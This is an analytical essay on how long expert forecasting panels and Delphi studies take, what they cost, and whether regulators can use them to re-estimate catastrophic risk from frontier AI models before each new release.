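A common estimate is that a three-round Delphi study takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz, who argue for replacing human panelists with language models, cite a 2009 text by Gordon for this figure. They did not measure it themselves, and it dates from long before anyone ran a panel on frontier AI, so it is best treated as a rule of thumb for planning.

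The dated studies fit it fairly well. Saeri and colleagues held their three rounds in September, October and November 2025. The reef study's two rounds took at least two months, and a third would have brought the total to nearly three.

What the three to four months include matters a lot to a regulator. Saeri and colleagues took their definitions of the 24 risks from an existing catalogue, the MIT AI Risk Repository, but before the first round they still had to build a database of experts, adapt a scale of harm and test the survey on six people who thought aloud as they filled it in. The test led them to raise the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already do more than $10 billion of damage a year. The paper came out in June 2026, seven months after the third round and about nine months after the first question.

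A regulator wouldn't need to wait for publication and could have read the averages in December 2025. A study of one risk would also take less time to analyse than a study of 24. But the regulator would still need some weeks to write and test the questions and recruit experts, and some more to check the answers and write a report. Four months is a realistic minimum for a new three-round panel unless the experts agree to much shorter rounds. With two rounds, as in SaferAI's study, an organiser might finish sooner.

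### What nuclear and food regulators have done

Regulators have run much larger elicitations than any of these. In NUREG-1150, a risk assessment that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1990, experts helped estimate what could go wrong at five American nuclear plants and how bad the consequences would be. Lorenz and Fritz report that several hundred experts estimated hundreds of parameters over multiple years. They don't say how many parameters each expert handled, so the total hours are unknown. As an illustration, 300 people each working one 40-hour week would have spent 12,000 person-hours, more than the highest estimate for XPT. People who worked on the study for years may have spent far more time on it.

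The commission used an existing method, which Jackson and colleagues trace to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex engineered system. A fault tree starts from a disaster, such as damage to the reactor core, and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. An event tree starts from one failure, such as a loss of coolant, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. By 1990 nuclear engineers had fifteen years of experience with this approach, whereas SaferAI had to develop much of its method while running its first studies.

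Another reason SaferAI rejected detailed attack trees was that cybercriminals attack thousands of different networks, and analysts would learn little about the others from a tree for one typical network. Nuclear engineers were studying a particular plant, so they could check a tree against drawings that showed its pumps, valves and backup generators.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has also tried to match the effort to the decision. Its guidance on earthquake hazard at nuclear sites sets out four levels of study. A small team can do the simplest level largely from published research, while the highest levels require formal workshops, a wider range of experts and continuous peer review, and can take years. An AI regulator could adopt a similar scale, with a quick check by a few experts for a minor update and a full panel for a model with new dangerous capabilities. It would have to set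 the criteria in advance, because developers would otherwise argue for the lowest level.

The European Food Safety Authority's 2014 guidance on expert elicitation divides the work among three groups. One defines the problem, another chooses the method and the experts, and a third carries out the elicitation. This makes it harder for one person to steer the result, which is useful when a company may challenge it. It also requires several people to spend time on a question before the first expert answers it.

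### Why a reactor can wait for the answer

The nuclear commission could spend years studying five plants because the plants would still be there, with largely the same reactors, when the report came out. Ice sheets, another subject of slow elicitations, change over decades and centuries, and Lorenz and Fritz could still use a 2019 expert study of the ice sheets' effect on sea level as a standard of comparison in 2026. If a study of a subject that changes this slowly costs several million dollars, its users can spread the cost over many years.

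AI systems change much faster, as SaferAI's tests show. Murray and colleagues report that GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024. For their October 2025 calculations, they used Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 55% as the state of the art. A panel that started with GPT-4o and took as long as NUREG-1150 would report on a model that attackers had long since replaced.

SaferAI tried to avoid this by asking experts for estimates conditional on capability levels instead of named models. A regulator would find the hardest task that a new model solves and look up the matching estimate. Murray and colleagues, in their methodology paper, expect this to make later rounds of estimation simpler. It is a good way to reuse a slow panel's work across several releases, provided that the test still measures what matters. The experts gave no estimates for models with capabilities beyond the hardest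 task on the list. The two tests also have no tasks on social engineering, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password, so a model could improve greatly at that without moving up a level.

Participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues discussed how attackers switch tactics and defenders close gaps from month to month, which can make an estimate out of date even if the model hasn't changed. Comparisons with a world without AI will also get harder. SaferAI was able to build its baselines from crime data collected before attackers used AI widely. As AI becomes part of ordinary hacking, there will be no such data for recent years, and researchers may have to run experiments in which some recruits attack with AI and others without it, which would add a cost that the nuclear studies didn't have.

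Most participants in that workshop thought that an organiser should update a risk model when the evidence changes substantially, not only on fixed dates. A much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack or a failed assumption could prompt an update. If the organiser has recorded which assumption supports which estimate, it need not repeat the whole elicitation. Suppose a new AI model affects only two of the ten factors in the ransomware risk model. Each expert would revise ten estimates instead of 50, which would take half a day per round at twenty estimates a day. Finding nine experts again could take longer than making the estimates, unless the original nine had agreed to stay available.

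## What standing panels save and what they cost

More than 300 AI experts have agreed to stay available in this way for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute sent the first survey in June 2025 and announced the panel that November. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The institute plans to survey the panel every month for at least three years and to repeat some questions every year.

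Each survey, which the institute calls a wave, has five or six questions on subjects such as AI companies' spending, test scores and the use of AI at work. For each question, panelists see background information, past data and the rule that will settle it. They then give a probability or a range and write down their reasons.

### The work that remains

A standing panel saves the most effort on recruitment. The institute listed 4,013 experts, and 280 of them (7%) completed at least one survey, compared with about one in five in the elicitations described above. Other participants joined on the recommendation of people already invited. People in the AI industry were the hardest to recruit, with 57 of the 1,640 listed taking part. At that rate, a regulator that wanted ten of them would need nearly 290 names.

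With a standing panel, the organiser has to set up payments, confidentiality terms and declarations of interest only once for each member. Training is also shorter, because returning panelists already know the software and how to express a forecast as a range.

Writing questions takes as long with a standing panel as without one. LEAP's staff take ideas from research papers, public statements and panelists' suggestions, then write detailed rules for deciding each outcome. Even so, Murphy and colleagues had to drop a question about AI in schools because forecasters had read it in opposite ways. Briefing doesn't get much shorter either, at least for a re-estimate, because even panelists who have forecast AI progress for a year have to read about the new model's test results and safeguards.

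The answers also need checking and explaining after every wave. In the first three waves, experts and superforecasters wrote over 600,000 words to explain their answers. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take about 40 hours, or 13 hours per wave, not counting the time to write a summary.

Summaries can also cause disputes. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment complains about the institute's short account of Wave 5, which described superforecasters as the "most bullish" group on when AI would beat their forecasting record. The full report added that many forecasters doubted how much such a result would mean, but the short account left out most of their reasons. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but a regulator's summary would have readers with equally strong interests.

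### Six to ten weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute has recently started a survey about every four weeks and left each one open for three. Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, Wave 9 began on 19 May, and Wave 10 ran from 16 June to 7 July. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers Wave 10.

The Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), its report on Wave 8, on 2 June, 43 days after the survey opened and 22 days after it closed. A question finished just in time for Wave 8 therefore had a published answer in about six weeks. One that had just missed the previous wave would have waited another month, or about ten weeks in total.

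Earlier reports took longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) appeared 56 days after its survey closed, although the institute released its first three reports together and may have finished this one sooner. Wave 4 closed on 20 December 2025, and by the time the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* appeared, a new model had overtaken one of its forecasts.

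A regulator with its own panel could start a survey on any day and read the median answers as soon as it closed. That might take three weeks, whereas a new three-round Delphi study takes about four months. But part of the time saved comes from leaving out the later rounds. LEAP's panelists answer each survey once, without group discussion and revision. Feedback and a second round on the reef study's schedule would add 20 days.

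### Why the grant can't be the whole budget

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,071,000 over two years to support the panel, or about $45,000 a month. The participation fees for a single wave come to more than that. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year of twelve surveys and superforecasters $1,000, with less for those who miss some. Members of the public get $8 per survey. Applied to the numbers who completed Wave 2, these rates give:

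| | Completed Wave 2 | Fee per survey | Total fees | Median time per survey, Waves 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 277 | $166.67 | $46,167 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 58 | $83.33 | $4,833 | 90 minutes |
| Public | 1,022 | $8.00 | $8,176 | 29 minutes |
| Total | 1,357 | | $59,176 | |

The institute completed ten waves between June 2025 and early July 2026. At that pace, it would run about 18 waves in two years and pay nearly $1.07 million in fees, almost exactly the size of the grant. That would leave nothing for staff, software or the prizes LEAP offers for accuracy and well-argued reasons. Murphy and colleagues also acknowledge support from a second funder, Craig Falls, and the institute has large general grants. The $45,000 a month is therefore one funder's contribution, and the full cost is probably much higher.

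The total fees depend mostly on the size of the panel. Ten experts at LEAP's rate would cost $1,667 per survey, so a small standing panel would spend nearly all its money on staff. The rate is generous for the time involved. An expert who takes 44 minutes earns about $227 an hour, while a superforecaster who takes 90 minutes earns about $56. The true rates are probably lower, because the software stops timing when someone leaves the page to look something up.

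### Paying for hours or for attendance

RAND, an American research organisation, pays forecasters for their time instead of for completed surveys. The RAND Forecasting Initiative pays all its Pro Forecasters the same rate for ten hours of forecasting a month. It chooses them from existing users of its website for their accuracy and participation over the past year, so their unpaid forecasting also serves as a selection test. The initiative tells recruits the rate but doesn't state it in its published terms. As a rough guide, ten hours would cost $556 at the hourly rate implied for LEAP's superforecasters and $2,273 at the rate for its experts.

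This arrangement suits a regulator that can't predict when a developer will submit a model. It could ask its forecasters to spend a whole month's hours on one urgent question. But in a quiet month it would have to pay them for forecasts it didn't need or let the arrangement lapse.

The Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects researchers' predictions about social science studies, runs a much cheaper panel. According to its *About the Forecasting Panel*, members receive $200 for each six months in which they complete at least 80% of the roughly 15 to 25 surveys. Someone who does the minimum completes 12 to 20 surveys and earns between $10 and $17 for each. After a year, members in the top half for accuracy receive another $300.

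The platform accepts graduate students as well as faculty and other researchers, which gives it a larger pool than a regulator would have for a topic like AI-assisted attacks on power grids. Its 80% rule also suits busy specialists poorly, because an expert who misses too many surveys early on can no longer earn the $200 and has little financial reason to continue. LEAP pays for each completed survey, so a panelist can skip a month and come back.

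### Eight minutes per question

LEAP keeps its experts partly by taking little of their time. The median time for a wave of five or six questions is 44 minutes, or seven to nine minutes per question, including the written reasons. XPT allowed up to 49 minutes per question, and an eight-hour elicitation day with the usual twenty questions allows 24.

Short surveys suit questions about broad trends but are a poor way to estimate the parts of a risk model. SaferAI's ransomware model needed up to 50 estimates per expert. A standing panel whose members each made five or six estimates a month would take nine or ten months to complete a single round of 50. A regulator could ask for one long session instead, but busy people often refuse that kind of commitment, and the regulator would lose much of the advantage of having recruited them for something easier.

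Wave 9 included a question close to one a regulator would ask. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The death threshold is similar to the one in California's law. But the forecast is for AI systems in general, like the figures from the 272-expert study, and it covers almost 25 years.

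In the same wave, experts also put the chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. These conditions describe the overall state of AI, whereas SaferAI's capability levels are tasks that a regulator can test a model on. To use the LEAP figures, a regulator would first have to decide how fast AI was progressing.

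### Who stays, and how staying changes the answers

Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by only 4% before the third. The 23% is hard to reconcile with the institute's other figures. If the 277 experts in Wave 2 were 77% of those in Wave 1, then Wave 1 had about 360 experts, but only 339 completed any of the first three waves. Even if all 339 had completed Wave 1, the fall would have been only 18%.

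LEAP's longer-term retention looks fairly good. The Forecasting Research Institute matched 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both Wave 1 and Wave 8, about nine months apart. At most 399 people in these two groups completed Wave 1, so at least 66% of those who did also completed Wave 8. By comparison, about half of XPT's experts reportedly dropped out within a few months. If a regulator's panel lost members at the same rate as LEAP, it would have to recruit about 15 people to have ten left after nine months, or keep recruiting replacements.

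Surveying the same people again shows whether they have changed their minds. In both waves, LEAP asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 means a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. Among those who answered twice, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. If a new panel had given the higher figures, it would have been unclear whether opinions had changed or the new panelists had always expected a larger effect.

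Repeated surveys can also change the people who take them, an effect that survey researchers call conditioning. LEAP plans to show panelists how accurate their past forecasts were, which may help them forecast better. But panelists may also move towards the group's published median, or repeat an old answer because it is easier than thinking again. In Wave 8, 74% of those who answered twice stayed within one point of their first forecast, which could reflect either stable opinions or habit. An organiser could investigate this by putting the same question to newly recruited experts at the same time, but that would require some of the recruitment that a standing panel is meant to avoid.

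A bias in the original membership also lasts as long as the panel does. Among LEAP's respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people invited. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted these groups to match the invitation list and found that their main results hardly changed. A panel of ten is too small for that kind of correction. If it has too many worried members, every estimate will probably be too high. The regulator could still use the panel to compare one model with the next, but it would be a poor check on the level of risk a developer claims.

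### Judging the same developers for years

A standing panel is harder to keep independent than one recruited for a single estimate. Twenty of LEAP's industry experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Their knowledge is valuable for general forecasts, and some panelists skip questions they have inside information about. In a re-estimation, a regulator would have to exclude the developer's employees and probably those of its direct competitors.

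A standing panel would need new declarations of interest before each estimate, not just when members join, because people change jobs. Some of the experts LEAP found through their academic papers were working for AI companies by the time they enrolled.

Familiarity creates subtler problems. If the same ten people assess every model from four or five developers, the developers can learn which evidence reassures the panelists. A panelist who said 0.5% last year may also be reluctant to say 5% this year, since that would suggest the first answer was wrong. A regulator could reduce both problems with fixed terms of service and a larger roster. It could draw ten people at random from a roster of 40 for each model, so that no developer would know in advance who would judge it, but it would then have to recruit and retain 40 people instead of ten.

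### The question about rapid progress

A dispute over a question in LEAP's first wave shows how easily a recurring survey can go wrong. The institute described three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and an effective collaborator in the moderate one, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans in most fields. The institute asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

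Panelists were asked to predict a share of votes, and the experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble that scenario, but a share of votes isn't a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean she has a 55% chance of winning.

Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mismatch. A pseudonymous writer on the same forum, titotal, raised it with the institute and published an analysis distinguishing the chance that progress will be rapid, the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer, and the share of panelists who will give that answer. The institute had asked for the share, but a footnote described the result as the chance that the panel would choose "rapid", and the main text presented it as the chance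 of rapid progress.

The difference can be large. Suppose a panelist believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 85% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens and 20% to do so if it doesn't, since some people will misjudge the evidence. Her best forecast of the vote share is then:

**(0.23 × 85%) + (0.77 × 20%) = 35%**

LEAP scores such answers by their squared error, so answering 35% should also earn her the best score. If she had instead answered 23%, with the same assumptions about the votes, that would mean she believed the chance of rapid progress was only about 5%.

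Hardly anyone probably did this arithmetic. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and one superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading it. Many others may have given their own probability of rapid progress, in which case the original report was roughly right by accident. The answers don't show how each person read the question, so no later analysis can recover what the experts believed.

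By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its text to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its research director, Ezra Karger, and his colleague Connacher Murphy still defended the design. They argued that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panelists' votes, and the institute can reward forecasters for predicting them. Karger also argued that a whole panel's verdict is more trustworthy than one stubborn expert's. He added that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings, so one flawed question changed little.

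titotal accepted that the rest of the report stood, but pointed out that few of its 18 questions dealt with AI progress in general and that readers were especially likely to quote this one. The suggested remedy was to ask panelists directly for their own probability and add a separate question about the vote that the institute could score. This would take panelists a few more minutes. In a re-estimation it would be well worth the time, because a regulator may have only one headline question and no other findings to fall back on.

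Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario already assumes a lot of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher. LEAP used slow and rapid scenarios again in Wave 9 as the conditions for its catastrophe forecasts, so an unclear definition in a standing panel can affect results a year later, on a different subject.

Correcting a recurring question makes its answers harder to compare over time. If the institute rewords the 2025 question before asking it again, it can't tell how much of any change in the answers comes from the new wording, but keeping the old wording would repeat the confusion. It could give each version to a random half of the panel once and measure the difference, but a panel of ten would be too small for that.

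## Panel timetables against model release dates

LEAP takes about six weeks to publish an answer to a question that is ready when a survey opens, and a new three-round Delphi study takes about four months. Whether a regulator can use either depends on how often developers release new models and how long before a release an outsider can examine one.

### Twenty-one releases in fifteen months

The table tracks the top tier of model that each of three companies offers to the public. For Anthropic, this was Claude Opus until June 2026, when it added a higher tier called Fable. Dates up to June 2026 come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Later dates come from company announcements and press reports, including TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The companies announced GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Argon about two weeks before most customers could use them, and the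 table gives the later date for both.

| Company | Model | Release | Days since previous |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | – |
| | GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | 98 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 28 |
| | GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 56 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 28 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | 49 |
| | GPT-5.6 | 9 Jul 2026 | 77 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | 56 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 Nov 2026 | 75 |
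| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | – |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 111 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 73 |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 70 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 12 |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 Sep 2026 | 84 |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 Nov 2026 | 69 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | – |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 Feb 2026 | 93 |
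| | Gemini 4 Argon | 13 Oct 2026 | 236 |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 Nov 2026 | 28 |

The median gap between top-model releases is eight weeks for OpenAI and ten for Anthropic. Google has too few gaps for a meaningful median. A regulator responsible for all three companies would have faced a new top model every 23 days on average. Including cheaper models would add many more dates. OpenAI's list of releases shows GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October.

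If a panel starts work on the day a model comes out, it has until the company's next release to report on the newest model. The 18 gaps in the table would have allowed the following:

| Exercise | Time needed | Gaps at least this long |
|---|---|---|
| XPT's forecasting stage | up to 22 weeks | 1 of 18 |
| New three-round Delphi study | about four months | 1 of 18 |
| LEAP question that just misses a survey | about ten weeks | 9 of 18 |
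| LEAP question ready when a survey opens | about six weeks | 14 of 18 |
| Median answers only, from a panel already recruited | three weeks | 17 of 18 |

Only the gap between Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon was long enough for a new Delphi study. A panel that began a four-month study of GPT-5.6 on 9 July would have reported on 9 November, two months after GPT-6 Astra came out and eight days before GPT-6.2 Astra did.

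Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, doesn't depend on how companies number their models. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 models to take the lead by June 2026. These models led for a median of about seven weeks each, and the longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. A four-month study of any of these models that has since lost the lead would have finished after another model had overtaken it.

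The index somewhat overstates the turnover, because Epoch counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader. For example, GPT-5.3 Codex scores 155.9 and GPT-5.2 Pro, which is eight weeks older, scores 154.7, but the uncertainty on each score is several points. Epoch expects that several leads would have lasted moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

A model can also stay in use long after a better one appears. Anthropic has promised not to retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027, so a four-month panel that started at its release would report at least eight months before the model could be retired. By contrast, the Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* describes Neon, released on 18 November, as the replacement for Gemini 4 Argon, which had opened to everyone only five weeks earlier.

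### One to four weeks of early access

A regulator that wants to influence a release needs a panel's estimate beforehand. The public had 27 days' warning with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model can reach that level by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and building working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused some internal work on the model and said that government agencies and safety organisations would test it.

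OpenAI confirmed on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model met the threshold, and rollout began two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got access first, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow within days.

A three-week survey would have fitted into those 27 days, with six left for writing the questions and reporting the answers. But the panelists would have had little public evidence to read in August. OpenAI published some test results on 1 September and held back more detail on its safety testing until the launch. A panel that relied on public evidence could not have started properly until the model was about to come out.

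Outside testers with private access see more, and see it earlier. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collects the access periods that testers and developers have reported:

| Model | Tester | Reported access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | most of the work done in one week |
| GPT-5 | METR | 28 days before release; preliminary results after 22 |
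| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | seven days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | two weeks; preliminary findings after ten days |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | eight days, ending two weeks before release |

METR's own report on GPT-5 also gives four weeks. These are only a handful of cases, and a blogger made the compilation, though much of it quotes the testers' reports and the developers' documents. The cases suggest that a panel with the same access as a technical tester would have one to four weeks. It would also need the testers' results, which might arrive only a few days before the release.

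Early access comes with conditions. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. In return, METR got access to the final model, to a version without the usual safeguards, and to the model's unedited reasoning. Ten panelists from ten employers might take weeks to agree to such terms. Members of a standing panel could sign in advance. However, a regulator shouldn't let a developer approve the panel's results, since the panel's purpose is to check that developer.

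The model may also change after the testers have finished. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not verify whether the safeguards in GPT-5.5's final configuration worked. OpenAI had addressed a weakness and relied on its own outside testers to confirm the fix. A panel in that position would have to either take the developer's word that the fix worked or estimate the risk both with and without a working fix.

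Staged releases give a panel some extra time. At the US government's request, OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to around 20 approved organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Forkast reports that the model went live about two weeks later, on 9 July. Google announced Argon on 30 September, in Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and opened it to everyone 13 days later.

Governments can also act after a release. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the US government forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and agencies, and Fable 5 returned within days of that. A panel estimate that took two weeks could have informed the decision on Mythos 5, but one that took three weeks would have arrived slightly late.

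### What the rules require, and when

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to providing a risk report by the time they put a covered model on the market. In some cases the full report may follow up to 15 working days later. Developers must revise it when something undermines its conclusions, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. The code generally calls for independent outside testing of the model. It doesn't require a forecasting panel, although it mentions expert panels as one possible source of background information.

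California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. In that report, the largest developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far third parties were involved, though they may report no involvement. They must also review their general safety framework at least once a year and send the state a summary of risks from internal use of their models every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

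New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese weekly news digest, reports that the state's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce it. Neither state's law calls for an independent panel to re-estimate the risk.

Under both the EU code and SB 53, a regulator may first see the developer's assessment on the day of release. A panel that begins with that document would then finish after customers have the model. To get an estimate sooner, the regulator would have to negotiate early access, as AISI does, or obtain a legal power that these rules don't give it.

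### Forecasts that models overtook

Even when a panel finishes on time, new results can make its answers obsolete. LEAP's fourth survey, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, asked experts to predict the best score any model would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, reaching the 2030 forecast before the institute had published it.

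According to Epoch's release dates, Claude Opus 4.5 came out four days after that survey opened, and GPT-5.2 came out nine days before it closed. Panelists who answered in the first days therefore had different evidence from those who answered in the last days, and the median combines both groups' forecasts. To avoid this, an organiser has to shorten the survey, or tell all panelists about a major release and let them revise their forecasts.

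The error looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The leading models had earlier solved one each, three different ones in total. The experts' median forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved. On such a small test, one or two lucky answers could move a conditional estimate up a level.

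The same thing nearly happened in LEAP's survey of April and May 2026. The median expert expected the best model at the end of the year to have an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours, meaning that it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes for one model, which was already 91% of the forecast with almost eight months of the year left.

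The institute's 2025 study of biological risk had the largest timing error of the three. It asked biosecurity experts what would happen if a language model matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most expected a model to reach that level after 2030. Tests by the institute and SecureBio indicated that OpenAI's o3, whose release Epoch dates to April 2025, had already reached it.

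The study was still useful because the experts had also given a conditional estimate. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model reached that level. Readers could use the 1.5% estimate as soon as o3 passed the test. The experts had been wrong by years about when a model would reach that level, but this error didn't affect the conditional estimate, which may still be wrong for other reasons.

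### Choosing when to ask again

Some releases hardly change the risk. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that this June 2026 model was much less capable at cybersecurity tasks than Anthropic's existing Opus models. GPT-5.1 scores 149.8 on Epoch's index, slightly below GPT-5, which came out three months earlier. A new panel on cyberattacks for either model would probably have wasted its members' time.

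The simplest alternative is an annual review, which lets a regulator book experts months ahead and compare one year with the next. But OpenAI released six more top models in the year after GPT-5, and its best score on Epoch's index had risen from 150 to 161 by April 2026. A regulator that held its review when GPT-5 was released would have ended the year relying on an estimate made for a much weaker model.

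METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two risk assessment exercises in 2026, one in February and March and one from August to October. Its method also covers the AI agents that developers use internally, which a review tied to releases would miss. OpenAI acknowledges in *Path to Astra* that a model with advanced cyber skills could do harm during development, before any customer has it. Reviews on a fixed schedule can cover that period, but a dangerous model may still arrive just after a review has ended.

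A regulator could instead call a panel only when a model crosses a capability threshold. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical, in February 2026, and put Astra at Critical in September. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra became the company's first public model to reach High for the ability to speed up AI research. There were six top-tier releases over the same period, so this rule would have led to three panels instead of six.

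OpenAI defines these thresholds and decides when a model has crossed them. A company that wanted to avoid a panel could delay the finding or interpret the threshold narrowly, so the regulator would do better to write its own thresholds and have an outside tester apply them. It should also start the panel when the developer can no longer rule out that a model has crossed one. For Astra, that would have started the panel 25 days earlier than waiting for confirmation.

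Capability thresholds also miss changes in price and availability. According to ASCII.jp, OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Sol comes within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on one programming test at about a fifth of the cost. If a cheap model reaches a level that only an expensive one had reached before, no new threshold is crossed, but many more attackers might be able to afford that capability. In SaferAI's risk models, this would increase the number of attempts but not change the difficulty of each step.

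A panel might have been able to handle the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 by updating only the estimates that the new model affected. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports the company's claim that Fable 5.2's safeguards against cyber and biological misuse are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. If an outside tester confirmed this, the experts could keep their estimates of how often the safeguards fail and revise only their estimates of what the model can do. They would need separate estimates for Mythos 5.2, which TecAdmin describes as the same model with fewer safeguards, sold only to verified organisations.

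If each round took half a day of work, a standing panel could perhaps complete two rounds of such an update, with feedback between them, in two weeks. That would have fitted into the four weeks METR had with GPT-5, but not the seven days AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Limited updates can hide a gradual increase in risk. If five successive releases each raise the risk by 10%, the total increase is 61% (1.1⁵ = 1.61), although an expert might have dismissed each step as too small to matter. The regulator would therefore still need a full panel from time to time.

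### When conditional estimates expire

Of these options, only a conditional estimate can give a number within a day, but it stops working once the test behind it no longer distinguishes between models.

Astra got every item right on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was also concerned that the model might have seen the test's material during training, so it built a new internal test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Any conditional estimates tied to ExploitBench would have put Astra and every stronger model after it at the top level. The regulator couldn't simply switch to the new test, because no expert had said what a given score on it would mean for the risk.

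An organiser can estimate in advance how long a set of conditional estimates will last. If capability on some measure doubles at a steady rate, then:

**Months until expiry = doubling time × log₂(highest level covered ÷ current level)**

If the 3.1-hour time horizon measured in May 2026 doubles every four months, a set of expert estimates for horizons up to 16 hours would last about nine and a half months (4 × log₂(16 ÷ 3.1) = 9.5). To last two years, the set would have to cover horizons up to 198 hours, or about five working weeks.

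Asking about higher capability levels gives every expert more work and makes the answers more speculative. An expert who has watched models complete three-hour tasks has some basis for judging what attackers could do with a model that can complete eight-hour tasks, but much less for one that can work alone for five weeks. Someone must also be able to build a test hard enough for each level, or the regulator won't know when a model has reached it.

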